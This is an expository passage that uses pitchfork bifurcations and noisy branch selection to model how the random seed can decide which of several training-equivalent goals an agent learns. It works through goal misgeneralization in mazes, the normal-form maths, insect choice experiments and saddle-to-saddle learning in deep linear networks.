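# Pitchfork bifurcations and arbitrary selection among equivalent goals

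## Attractors, symmetry and goals that training cannot tell apart

Training sometimes rewards several goals equally, and a machine learning system ends up pursuing one of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded a software agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then moved it to mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line lay in the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had never favoured colour over shape.

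The pitchfork bifurcation is a standard mathematical model of an arbitrary choice. As a parameter varies, one symmetric equilibrium becomes unstable and two mirror-image equilibria branch off. The law of motion is the same for both, so something else must determine which one the system reaches. Neural network training has similar moments, so a trained system's goal may be an accident of the random numbers that started the run.

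### A ball in one valley, then in two

Suppose a ball rolls with friction on a surface whose height at position x is 2x² + x⁴, a curve from the LibreTexts chapter *Bifurcation and Point Attractors*. The curve has a single valley with its floor at x = 0, and the ball comes to rest there wherever it starts. The valley floor is an attractor, meaning a state, or set of states, to which a system returns from all nearby starting points. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends in that attractor. Because this curve has only one valley, the basin is the whole line.

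If the height is instead 8 − 4x² + ½x⁴, the middle becomes a hump of height 8, with valley floors at x = −2 and x = +2. Replacing x by −x gives the same height everywhere, so this reflection is a symmetry, meaning a transformation that leaves the law of motion unchanged. The reflection swaps the two floors where the ball can settle, so neither is symmetric on its own. The only point it leaves in place is the top of the hump, and a ball balanced there rolls off at the slightest push.

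If the ball moves slowly, as if through honey, it ends at +2 from any start to the right of the hump and at −2 from any start to the left. A ball with momentum is harder to predict because it may cross the hump several times before friction traps it. LibreTexts notes that the valley it ends in then depends on exactly where it started and on the damping. Near the border between the basins, a very small difference at the start changes the result.

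Gradually raising the middle of the surface turns one valley into two. A pitchfork bifurcation occurs when the valley floor at x = 0 becomes a hump. Its standard equation, called the normal form, is dx/dt = rx − x³. Biologists use the same image for the states of a cell. For example, a diagram in *From actin waves to mechanism and back* shows a valley turning into a hilltop between two new valleys.

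Mathematicians define attractors in different ways. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, proposed a looser definition that does not require stability. It requires that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending in the set, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same points. Even under the stricter definition, the probability that a random starting point leads to an attractor is the probability that it falls in the attractor's basin. On the two-valley surface, this is one half for each valley if starts on the left and right are equally likely. Tilting the surface slightly or shifting the starting points changes these odds.

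### Training as motion downhill

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number measuring how badly the network does on its training data. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its slope and η the step size. Over thousands of steps, the weights move down a surface much like the ball's, but with one horizontal direction for each weight. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, uses similar steps to move towards higher reward.

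Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)², starting from a guess of 1. The slope at 1 is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the guess moves to 1.004, and it keeps rising until it settles at 1.41421. If someone changed the guess to 1.3 halfway through, the program would still reach the same answer.

The function has two minima with the same loss, at the square roots 1.41421 and −1.41421, and the sign of the first guess determines which one it reaches. A guess of −1, for example, ends at −1.41421. A guess of exactly 0 doesn't move, because the slope there is zero. So the essay is not quite right to allow the first guess to be "any number whatsoever".

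In a real network a random number generator supplies the first guess for every weight. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, such as initial weights and data order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the end result of training for T steps as

θ_T = 𝒯ᵀ(θ₀; ξ),

where θ₀ stands for the initial weights, 𝒯 for one training step, and ξ for all the randomness that enters along the way. Hold ξ fixed and the outcome depends on θ₀ alone, as it does for the ball. They found that changing as little as one weight early in training sent two otherwise identical runs to different low-loss regions, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on.

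A random seed controls different things in different experiments. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines an image generator in which separate random draws set the initial weights, the order of the data and the noise added at each training step. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used a seed that set both their agents' initial weights and the mazes they trained in. A result that changes with the seed is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that initialization made the difference.

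The effects of the separate influences also don't simply add together. In *The FID Lottery*, the standard deviation of an image-quality score between runs was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the training noise varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. Reruns with the same seed still differed slightly, because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order and rounds differently, but the random draws accounted for most of the spread.

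*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows a similar pattern for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and their variances added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five runs, but either source alone seems able to produce most of the variation.

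Those differences in score are small, and they don't show whether the runs behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports models for which neither initial weights nor data order affected accuracy on familiar kinds of input. Their accuracy off-distribution (on kinds of inputs or situations that did not occur in training) varied by at least 10% in a plurality of cases and by more than 90% in the most extreme. A network's training score can therefore be a poor guide to which of several solutions it has found.

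### What counts as a goal

Here, a goal is the outcome that a trained system reliably reaches from many starting points, including off-distribution ones. If an agent heads for the yellow object from any corner of an unfamiliar maze, and finds another route when a wall blocks the first, then reaching the yellow object is its goal. This definition assumes nothing about inner desires. *The ground of optimization* similarly defines an optimizing system by its tendency to move from a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target states despite disturbances. It requires no separate mind to do the optimizing, and a ball in a valley is a weak example.

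During training, the weights move across the loss surface. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent moves through the maze. A goal is an attractor of the agent's motion, but the motion of the weights determines which of the possible goals the agent ends up with.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that an agent appears to be maximizing, whatever its designers intended. They also propose a test for whether an agent has one. The test compares two probabilities of the agent's path through a new environment, one averaged over agents that each pursue some reward and the other over fixed rules of behaviour that need not pursue anything. If the first probability is higher on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. An agent that merely gets stuck in a corner has lost a capability, which is a different failure from pursuing another goal.

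There are serious objections to inferring goals from behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal, so we need a further principle to choose the descriptions worth having. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse in a maze. If the maze has no cheese, looking for cheese and wandering at random are the same behaviour. If the mouse does run to a piece of cheese, its behaviour doesn't show whether its goal is that piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

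They may well be right about that, but comparing two runs of the same training doesn't require a full description of either agent's goal. An experimenter can name two outcomes in advance, put both trained agents in the same test mazes and count how often each agent reaches each outcome. If one goes to the gem and the other to the line, their goals differ in a way that matters. Some finer differences would still be missed. An agent that picks a yellow gem over a red line might be approaching yellow or avoiding red, and only a further test with other objects would separate the two. Two runs that agree on every test so far may therefore still differ on one that nobody has tried.

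### Three ways for solutions to be equivalent

People call two results of training "equivalent" for quite different reasons, and whether a new seed can change the goal depends on the reason.

Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units (intermediate computing elements) along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs. A change of weights that leaves the output the same on every input is called a parameter symmetry. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where g is the change and θ the weights. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that anything that changes under such a transformation is a property of the particular weights and not of the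 learned function. A goal defined by the network's behaviour therefore stays the same under any parameter symmetry.

Two goals are training-equivalent if they earn the same loss or reward in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward until someone moves the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the resulting failure as a proxy goal encouraging much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not in new environments.

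Training can be strongly biased towards one of two goals that earn the same reward, because one may be easier to learn. It may rely on a simpler feature of the image, or bring reward sooner to a partly trained agent. Langosco and colleagues expected learned proxies to have advantages of this kind, and they report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

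The two-valley surface most closely matches a pair of goals that an exact symmetry of the task swaps, like driving on the left and driving on the right. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines such a symmetry as a relabelling φ of states, actions and observations that leaves the task unchanged. Taking the relabelled action φ(a) in the relabelled state φ(s) leads to the relabelled next state φ(s′) with the same probability as before, P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), and earns the same reward. Such goals always earn equal reward in training, so they are a special case of training-equivalent goals. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that learning may arrive at either goal unless something like initialization or extra reward terms biases it.

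If the learning algorithm respects the symmetry and every random draw is as probable as its mirror image, then each run that ends with driving on the left has an equally probable counterpart that ends with driving on the right. Over many seeds, the two outcomes should therefore occur about equally often. The argument fails if the network's design or its initial weights favour one side. It also fails for the gem and the line, since no relabelling of the maze task turns colour into shape.

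When researchers repeat training with the same network, algorithm, task and reward but a new seed, whether the goal changes depends on how the possible outcomes are related. If the outcomes differ only by a parameter symmetry, the goal is the same by definition. If an exact symmetry exchanges two goals and the random draws are unbiased, two independent runs should end up with different goals about half the time. No such rule exists for other training-equivalent goals, so researchers have to run experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining a maze agent with a new seed could change its preference. To identify which random draw was responsible, an experimenter has to vary one source of randomness and hold the others fixed. If two runs start from identical weights, receive their data in a different order and end up with different goals, then the initial weights alone did not determine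 the goal.

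## The pitchfork bifurcation and what decides the branch

The normal form of the pitchfork, dx/dt = rx − x³, has a single variable and a neural network can have billions, but the equation can still describe a large system near the point where a symmetric state loses stability. The lecture notes *Introduction to Dynamical Systems* explain that a few modes of motion often govern all the others, an effect Haken called "slaving", and an equation for those modes then captures the change. The starting point, random noise and any small asymmetry enter the equation as separate terms, so we can calculate how much each contributes to the outcome.

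### Equilibria and stability

The system is at rest wherever x(r − x²) = 0. One solution is x = 0, whatever the value of r. If r is positive, there are two more, at x = +√r and x = −√r.

A small displacement u from an equilibrium changes at the rate (r − 3x²)u, where r − 3x² is the slope of the right-hand side at that equilibrium. At x = 0 the rate is ru, so displacements shrink when r is negative and grow exponentially when r is positive. At x = ±√r the rate is −2ru, so the two outer equilibria are stable whenever they exist. With r = 4, for example, a displacement from 0 grows like e^(4t), and one from +2 or −2 shrinks like e^(−8t).

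The system can also be pictured as moving downhill on the curve V(x) = −½rx² + ¼x⁴, because dx/dt = −dV/dx. When r is positive, the hump at x = 0 is r²/4 higher than the two valley floors. That height is 0.25 at r = 1 but only 0.000025 at r = 0.01, so weak noise can carry the system back and forth between the valleys just after the bifurcation but rarely does once r has grown.

At r = 0 the system still returns to the centre, but very slowly. A displacement of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve, compared with about 0.7 at r = −1. While the return is this slow, even a weak push can move the system a long way.

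In the subcritical form, dx/dt = rx + x³, the outer equilibria are unstable and exist only for negative r. When the centre loses stability, the system therefore has no nearby stable equilibrium and moves far away.

### Why symmetry leads to a pitchfork

Any smooth law of motion in one variable has a power series near x = 0,

dx/dt = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …,

in which each coefficient may depend on the parameter. If the reflection from x to −x is a symmetry, the mirror image of every possible motion must also obey the law. The velocity at −x must then be equal and opposite to the velocity at x. But a₀ and a₂x² contribute the same velocity at both points, so a₀ and a₂ have to be zero. The same argument removes every even power of x, as Berglund's lecture notes *Geometrical theory of dynamical systems* show.

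That leaves a₁x + a₃x³ and higher odd powers. When a₁ passes through zero as the parameter varies, the centre changes stability. If a₃ is negative then, rescaling turns the leading terms into rx − x³. Pitchforks are typical of systems with a reflection symmetry because they require no further coincidence.

Without the symmetry, a₀ and a₂ are generally nonzero. Rosales (2004), in *Bifurcations*, warns against assuming that a quantity is exactly zero unless some known feature of the system keeps it there, since an arbitrarily small disturbance would otherwise make it nonzero. Asymmetric systems typically undergo a saddle-node bifurcation, in which one stable and one unstable equilibrium appear together or merge and vanish. *Stable and non-symmetric pitchfork bifurcations* (2018), however, constructs asymmetric systems that undergo a pitchfork, so reflection symmetry is not strictly necessary,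 but some other constraint must replace it.

### What a small bias does to the branches

The simplest asymmetry is a constant push h, which gives

dx/dt = h + rx − x³.

When h = 0.05 and r = −1, there is one stable equilibrium, at about x = 0.05. As r rises, this equilibrium moves steadily to the right, reaching x = 0.37 at r = 0 and x = 1.02 at r = 1, and it stays stable throughout. If r rises slowly and there is no noise, a system that starts at this equilibrium follows it and always ends on the positive side.

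Equilibria appear on the negative side only later, as a pair with one stable and one unstable. Where the pair appears, the velocity and its slope are both zero, so r = 3x² and h = −2x³. This gives x = −(h/2)^⅓ and r = 3(h/2)^⅔. The preferred branch is by then at 2(h/2)^⅓, so the gap between them is 3(h/2)^⅓. For h = 0.05, the pair appears at x = −0.29 when r = 0.26, and the gap is 0.88. This is the imperfect pitchfork, with one continuous branch on the side that the bias favours and a second, detached branch on the other. *Elastic snap-through instabilities are governed by geometric symmetries* (2023) describes the same change in elastic structures, where breaking the left-right symmetry turns a pitchfork into a bifurcation that is locally a saddle-node.

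Because the gap depends on the cube root of h, a bias of only 0.001 opens a gap of 0.24. The same bias shifts the resting state by only 0.001 at r = −1, but by 0.1 at r = 0. *Homochiral growth through enantiomeric cross-inhibition* reports similar sensitivity in a model of growing molecular chains, where a bias parameter of 0.001 produced a relatively large gap. In that model, the system could reach the detached stable branch only after a push of finite size.

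The asymmetry is much harder to see far from the critical point. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates this with two rods that buckle up or down. Small imperfections, of size 0.1 and 0.03, separate the branches near the critical point, but further away the diagram looks much like a perfect pitchfork. An observer who sees only the two final states could easily think they were equally likely.

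Goals that merely earn the same reward are usually in this position. Equal reward in training makes two valley floors equally low, but it doesn't constrain the ground between them. For example, the surface with height (x² − 1)²(1 + 0.2x), for x between −2 and 2, has valley floors of height 0 at x = −1 and x = +1. But the ground at x = 0 slopes down to the left, and the top of the hump is at about x = 0.05. A ball released at 0 always rolls to −1. If starting points are normally distributed around 0, about 69% of balls end at −1 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and practically all do when it is 0.01.

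In the maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, no reflection swaps the gem and the line, so an exactly balanced choice between those goals would be a coincidence. The imperfect pitchfork is therefore the better starting model, and the strength of its bias has to be measured by experiment.

### Starting at the unstable point

No real system starts exactly at the unstable equilibrium. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and in some chemical models any excess of one form grows exponentially until the other disappears. *Homochirality* (2020) points out that a supposedly equal mixture of N molecules has a typical fractional imbalance of 1/√N, or about one part in 10¹² for a mole. An imbalance that grows like e^(rt) takes only about 28/r to rise from 10⁻¹² to order one. In repeated simulations from equal mixtures, one form always took over completely, each in about half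 the runs.

With a bias the odds are no longer even. Suppose that r is fixed and positive, and that the starting points have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Close to the top of the hump x³ is negligible, so

dx = (rx + h) dt + s dW,

where dW is a random kick with mean zero and variance dt, and s is the strength of the noise. Multiplying by e^(−rt) removes the exponential growth and leaves only the starting point and the pushes:

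x(t)e^(−rt) = x(0) + (h/r)(1 − e^(−rt)) + s∫e^(−ru) dW,

with the integral running from time 0 to t.

As t grows, the right-hand side settles to a fixed number for each run, and the sign of that number determines the branch. It has a normal distribution with mean h/r. Its variance is σ² from the starting point plus s²/2r from the noise. The chance of ending on the positive branch is therefore

P₊ = Φ( (h/r) / √(σ² + s²/2r) ),

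where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

The table gives this chance for r = 1 and σ = 0.01, first with no noise and then with a little.

| Bias h | No noise (s = 0) | Some noise (s = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 54% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 72% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 88% |

A bias of 0.02 has the same effect on the outcome as moving every starting point 0.02 to the right, which is twice the spread of the starting points. The bias is tiny compared with the final states at about +1 and −1, but what matters is its size relative to the other influences when the centre is unstable.

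A random seed controls both the starting point and the noise, and the formula separates their effects. If h = 0, r = 1, and every run starts at exactly x = 0.01 with noise of strength 0.02, the chance of ending on the positive branch is Φ(0.01/0.0141), or 76%. Two such runs with independent noise end on the same branch only 64% of the time. Without noise, they always end on the same branch. The corresponding experiment on a network is to rerun training from identical initial weights with a different data order.

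Early kicks affect the choice of branch more than late ones because the instability has longer to amplify them. A kick at time u contributes in proportion to e^(−ru), so half of the noise's total variance comes from the first 0.35/r units of time, and 95% from the first 1.5/r. A late push must be much larger to have the same effect, which matters for attempts to steer training.

The calculation is reliable only if h, s and σ are small enough that the system moves well away from the centre before the cubic term matters. It also describes only one path off the hump, with two possible outcomes, left or right.

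### Sweeping slowly through the critical point

In many systems r is not fixed but rises gradually from negative to positive. Let r = γt, so that the sweep reaches the critical point at t = 0 with speed γ. Near the centre the equation becomes

dx = (γtx + h) dt + s dW.

Jansons and Lythe, in *Stochastic calculus*, solve this equation for h = 0, and the bias adds one more term to their solution. Multiplying by e^(−γt²/2) again removes the growth. If the sweep starts far below the critical point, then long after the crossing

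x(t)e^(−γt²/2) ≈ h∫e^(−γu²/2) du + s∫e^(−γu²/2) dW,

with both integrals running over all times u. The first term equals h√(2π/γ). The second is random, with mean zero and variance s²∫e^(−γu²) du = s²√(π/γ). The mean divided by the standard deviation is √2(h/s)(π/γ)^¼, so the chance of the positive branch is Φ of that number. In terms of the error function erf, which satisfies Φ(√2 z) = ½[1 + erf(z)], the result is

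P₊ = ½[1 + erf( (h/s)(π/γ)^¼ )].

The fourth root comes from the time T, roughly 1/√γ, that the system spends near the critical point, where it neither returns to the centre nor leaves it quickly. During that time the steady bias moves the system by about hT, while the random kicks spread it by only about s√T because they partly cancel. The ratio of the two is (h/s)√T, which is proportional to (h/s)γ^(−¼).

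With a bias of h = 0.05 and noise of s = 0.1, the chance of taking the favoured branch is about 83% at a sweep speed of γ = 1 and about 99.85% at γ = 0.01. The second figure is approximate because s equals √γ there, which is the edge of the range in which one can safely ignore the cubic term. If the bias is only a tenth of the noise, the chances are 57%, 72% and 97% at speeds of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, provided that s stays well below √γ. A slow enough sweep therefore makes even a very small bias decisive, but halving the bias requires a sweep sixteen times slower to keep the same odds.

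In *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions*, Nené, Rivington and Zaikin (2018) study how cells settle into one of two states and give the same expression as a proportionality. They also simulated the full equation, including the cubic term, with 1,000 trajectories for each setting. In one experiment, the system started in the two-valley region, moved into the one-valley region, and then returned. With h = 0.05, s = 0.1 and γ = 1, once the excursion was long enough, roughly 80% of trajectories reached the favoured branch wherever they had started, which is close to the formula's 83%.

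The noise's distribution mattered as well as its size. When Nené and colleagues replaced the normal distribution of kicks with one that occasionally produces very large kicks, the figure in the same experiment fell to about 60%. The error-function formula assumes many small kicks, so it can be badly wrong for a system that receives a few large ones.

The formula builds on Kondepudi and Nelson's 1980s work on the handedness of life. Living things on Earth use almost exclusively one form of their amino acids, and the weak nuclear force favours one form by a minute amount. *Selection of Molecular Chirality by Extremely Weak Chiral Interactions* reports that an influence of this size could determine the dominant form with about 98% probability over some 15,000 years. In the formula, a probability of 98% requires (h/s)(π/γ)^¼ to be about 1.45. A bias a thousand times weaker than the noise would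 need a sweep speed of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ to reach that probability.

*Homochirality* argues that finding out whether this happened on the early Earth would require realistic concentrations of the chemicals in early cells, to compare the random fluctuations with the effect of the weak force. The mechanism can, however, be studied in a laboratory. In *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986) built an electronic circuit with a slowly rising control parameter and noise whose average was slightly off zero. They measured how often the circuit ended on each branch and compared the results with the theory developed for molecules.

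### When the start matters and when noise replaces it

A slow sweep also erases the starting point, because the system keeps returning towards the centre while r is negative. If the sweep begins at r = −1, an initial displacement shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/(2γ)) by the time r reaches zero. At γ = 0.01 that factor is about 2 × 10⁻²², so almost any noise is larger than what remains of the displacement. At γ = 1 the factor is 0.61, so the starting point still matters.

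Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved bounds on when noisy paths leave the centre in the symmetric case. For noise well below √γ but not extraordinarily small, the paths typically stay near x = 0 until r reaches about √γ. They then leave with high probability before r exceeds a constant multiple of √(γ|ln s|). The probability of each branch is close to one half whatever the initial condition, and the noise determines which one a given path takes.

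The system can therefore stay near the centre for some time after the centre has become unstable. Jansons and Lythe put the typical departure at r = √(2γ|ln s|). For γ = 0.01 and s = 0.001, this is about 0.37, when the two outer equilibria are already at +0.61 and −0.61. Noise a thousand times weaker delays the departure only to about r = 0.53, because the delay depends on the logarithm of s.

If s is as large as √γ or larger, noise dominates near the critical point, and paths may switch sides several times before they settle. If s is exponentially small, of order e^(−K/γ) for a large enough constant K, the side on which the path starts decides the branch. The displacement shrinks while r is negative and regrows at the same rate while r is positive, so a path that starts at r = −1 leaves the centre near r = +1.

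Two systems with identical branches can therefore differ in what determines which branch they take. If a system rests in a single valley while r rises slowly, noise and bias determine the outcome. If it starts on the hump, its initial displacement also matters. Networks that start with very small weights are closer to the second case because they begin near a saddle. In deep linear networks, the early growth follows an equation much like the pitchfork's.

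### Flies and locusts between two pillars

Animals choosing between identical targets show a comparable sudden split. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, put single fruit flies and desert locusts in a virtual white landscape containing identical black pillars. Both species tend to approach tall dark objects. When there were two pillars, most of the insects that chose one began by heading for the space between them. They turned towards a single pillar once the angle between the two, as seen by the insect, reached about 110° for flies and 90° for locusts. The choice of pillar was random.

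Poor eyesight does not explain the late turn, because flies can resolve directions about 8° apart and locusts about 2°, which is enough to tell the pillars apart long before they turned. Measurements of the insects' heading showed that they were pointing between the pillars, so their path down the middle was not just an average produced by switching attention from one pillar to the other.

Sridhar and colleagues had predicted the split from a model of the brain in which groups of neurons represent directions. Groups excite one another if their directions are similar and inhibit one another if they are different. While the angle between the targets is small, the network settles on the average direction. Beyond a critical angle, it switches to one target or the other. The angle corresponds to r, and the animal's own movement sweeps it upward. Just before the switch, the model becomes highly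 sensitive to small differences between the targets, much as a small h has its largest effect near r = 0.

The match with the normal form is not exact. For some settings, the average direction and the single-target directions are both possible over a range of angles, whereas in dx/dt = rx − x³ the centre and the outer branches are never stable at the same time.

About 30% of the insects did not follow this pattern and went straight to one pillar. One explanation the researchers discuss is that individuals vary in how strongly they orient towards an object, which in flies is linked to chance differences in the wiring of the visual system. Another is handedness. In an earlier experiment with a Y-shaped maze, about a quarter of fruit flies had a strong and lasting preference for turning left or right, which they did not inherit.

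In the imperfect pitchfork, such a fly has its own h, positive or negative. This makes an even split harder to interpret. If half the flies were strongly biased to the left and half to the right, the group would still divide equally, even though each fly's choice was almost fully predictable. Only repeated trials with the same fly could distinguish a lasting bias from noise in a single trial.

### More than two outcomes

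With three pillars, the flies and locusts made two choices in succession. They first headed in the average direction of all three, then ruled out one of the outer pillars and headed between the remaining two, and finally turned towards one of those. A choice among several targets became a series of pitchfork-like splits, and an early split limited which targets the animals could choose later.

Other systems have several competing states available at once. McKane and Tarlie (2001), in *Unstable decay and state selection*, studied two growing quantities that suppress each other. One version of their equations is

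dx/dt = 2x − 4xy² − 0.2x³ and dy/dt = 2y − 4yx² − 0.2y³,

with noise added to both. The origin is the top of a hill. Four valleys run outwards along the axes, with their floors about 3.2 from the origin. Between neighbouring valleys lie four saddles, at x = ±0.69 and y = ±0.69.

A path wanders near the origin until either x or y passes 0.69 in size. By then it has effectively entered one of the valleys, and only an extraordinarily rare series of kicks could move it into another. The probabilities therefore depend on the saddles, not the valley floors. McKane and Tarlie also found that keeping only the linear terms near the origin, as the one-variable formulas do, doesn't give the right probabilities, because both the noise and the interaction between x and y matter while the path is being drawn into a valley. In their example, the outcome is practically settled before the system has covered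 a quarter of the distance to its final state.

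## Saddle-to-saddle training in deep linear networks

A network with only two weights can already end in either of two mirror-image solutions. Suppose it has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity, so that it computes f(x) = abx from the weights a and b. The training data call for f(x) = sx, where s is positive and the inputs have a mean square of 1. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalizes large weights with a strength λ. The loss is then

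½(s − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

This is the smallest deep linear network, meaning a network of several weight matrices multiplied together with no nonlinearity between them. Such networks can compute only linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because the slope for each weight depends on the other weights. Training shows the same plateaus and sudden drops that researchers see in larger networks.

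### A pitchfork with two weights

With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion called gradient flow. Here it obeys

da/dt = b(s − ab) − λa and db/dt = a(s − ab) − λb.

On the line a = b = w, both equations reduce to

dw/dt = (s − λ)w − w³,

which is the normal form of the pitchfork with r = s − λ. The weights therefore shrink to zero if λ is larger than s, and settle at +√(s − λ) or −√(s − λ) if it is smaller. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, analyse the same loss and find that its two minima merge at λ = s.

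With s = 1 and λ = 0.19, for example, the weights end at either +0.9 and +0.9 or −0.9 and −0.9. Their product is 0.81 in both cases, so reversing both signs is a parameter symmetry, and the network behaves the same on either branch.

Most starting points are not on the line a = b. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d(a + b)/dt = (s − λ − ab)(a + b) and d(a − b)/dt = −(s + λ − ab)(a − b).

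The sum a + b changes at a rate that is a multiple of itself, so it can never cross zero, and its initial sign determines the branch. While the weights are small, the difference a − b shrinks toward zero. If a = 0.003 and b = −0.001, the sum is positive and both weights end up positive, even though b started negative.

In this network, the initial weights alone determine the branch, even when the data order is random. Suppose a training step of size η uses a single example with input x and an error ε in its label. The step multiplies a + b by 1 + η[x²(s − ab) + xε − λ], which is positive unless the step is very large, so a + b keeps its sign. Unlike the additive kicks in the pitchfork calculation, which could push a system across the centre, the kicks here are proportional to a + b and vanish at the centre.

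### Changing the penalty and training at a fixed penalty

The pitchfork occurs when λ passes through s. In an ordinary training run λ is constant, so there is no bifurcation. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss surface has the same two minima throughout training, and the same saddle at a = b = 0. A saddle is a point of zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. At this one, the curvature of the loss is λ − s = −0.9 along a = b and λ + s = 1.1 along a = −b. Small initial weights put the network near the saddle, and training moves it away.

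The two events look alike because the same normal form describes how the weights leave the saddle. Here, however, r stays fixed, so the weights move like a ball released near the top of an existing hump.

Researchers sweep λ deliberately to study the loss surface. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) lowered the penalty on linear networks with many inputs and outputs, and derived a series of transitions, one for each independent component of the task. With one hidden layer, and under an assumption about how the data line up, the component of strength s grows continuously from zero once λ falls below s.

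The pitchfork disappears with more hidden layers. For three equal weights, a = b = c = w, the loss becomes ½(s − w³)² + (3/2)λw². Replacing w by −w now changes the output, so the reflection symmetry is gone. Near zero, the quadratic penalty outweighs the cubic term, so w = 0 is stable for every positive λ. With s = 1, a second minimum appears as λ falls to about 0.47 and becomes the lower of the two at about 0.40, where the product w³ is already 0.5. Ladewig and colleagues call this a first-order transition, by analogy with water freezing.

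Slowly sweeping a three-weight network from high λ to low would therefore leave it stuck at zero, although a better minimum exists. Ersoy and colleagues warn that following a single network as λ changes can give a different result from comparing the best solutions at each λ. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports sweeps of this kind for a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, in which the transitions corresponded to learning or unlearning particular features. Those experiments map the loss surface, but they don't show that a bifurcation happens while one network trains at a fixed penalty. The rest of this section covers ordinary training at a fixed penalty, with λ = 0 unless stated otherwise.

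### Learning one component at a time

When a network has several inputs and outputs, the target is a matrix M instead of a number. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of components with nonzero strength.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network for initial weights that already line up with these directions. The components then don't interact. If pᵢ is how much of component i the network has learned, and sᵢ is its strength in the target,

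dpᵢ/dt = 2(sᵢ − pᵢ)pᵢ.

This is the two-weight network again, with p = ab and a = b. If both weights start at size σ, then p starts at σ² and follows an S-shaped curve,

p(t) = s / [1 + (s/σ² − 1)e^(−2st)].

It reaches half its final value at about t = (1/s) ln(√s/σ), which is the length of the plateau. The table gives this time for three strengths.

| Strength s | Start σ = 0.001 | Start σ = 10⁻⁶ |
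|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 26.9 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/s, however small the initial weights are. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus without slowing the rises, which makes the steps in the loss curve more distinct. For a target with these three components, the loss starts near 2.63 and drops to about 0.63, then 0.13, then 0. In these saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the network spends each plateau before the last close to a saddle at which it has learned the strongest components and none of the others.

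The target determines the order in which the network learns the components. A different seed changes the signs of the weights and, when the initial weights are small, slightly changes the timing. The network will still learn a component of strength 2 before one of strength 0.5 unless the initial weights enormously favour the weaker one.

Random batches of data don't seem to disturb this order either. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained a six-layer linear network on a target with five components. The network learned them from strongest to weakest with both exact gradients and gradients from random batches, though random batches took longer. They explain this result with a theory that assumes aligned weights, in which the noise in each component peaks before the network has fully learned it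 and, if the labels contain no errors, falls to zero afterwards. Their experiments suggested that the noise behaves the same way when the weights aren't aligned.

### What happens from a random start

In practice, initial weights are random and aren't aligned with any particular direction. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies how gradient flow behaves when such weights are chosen closer and closer to zero.

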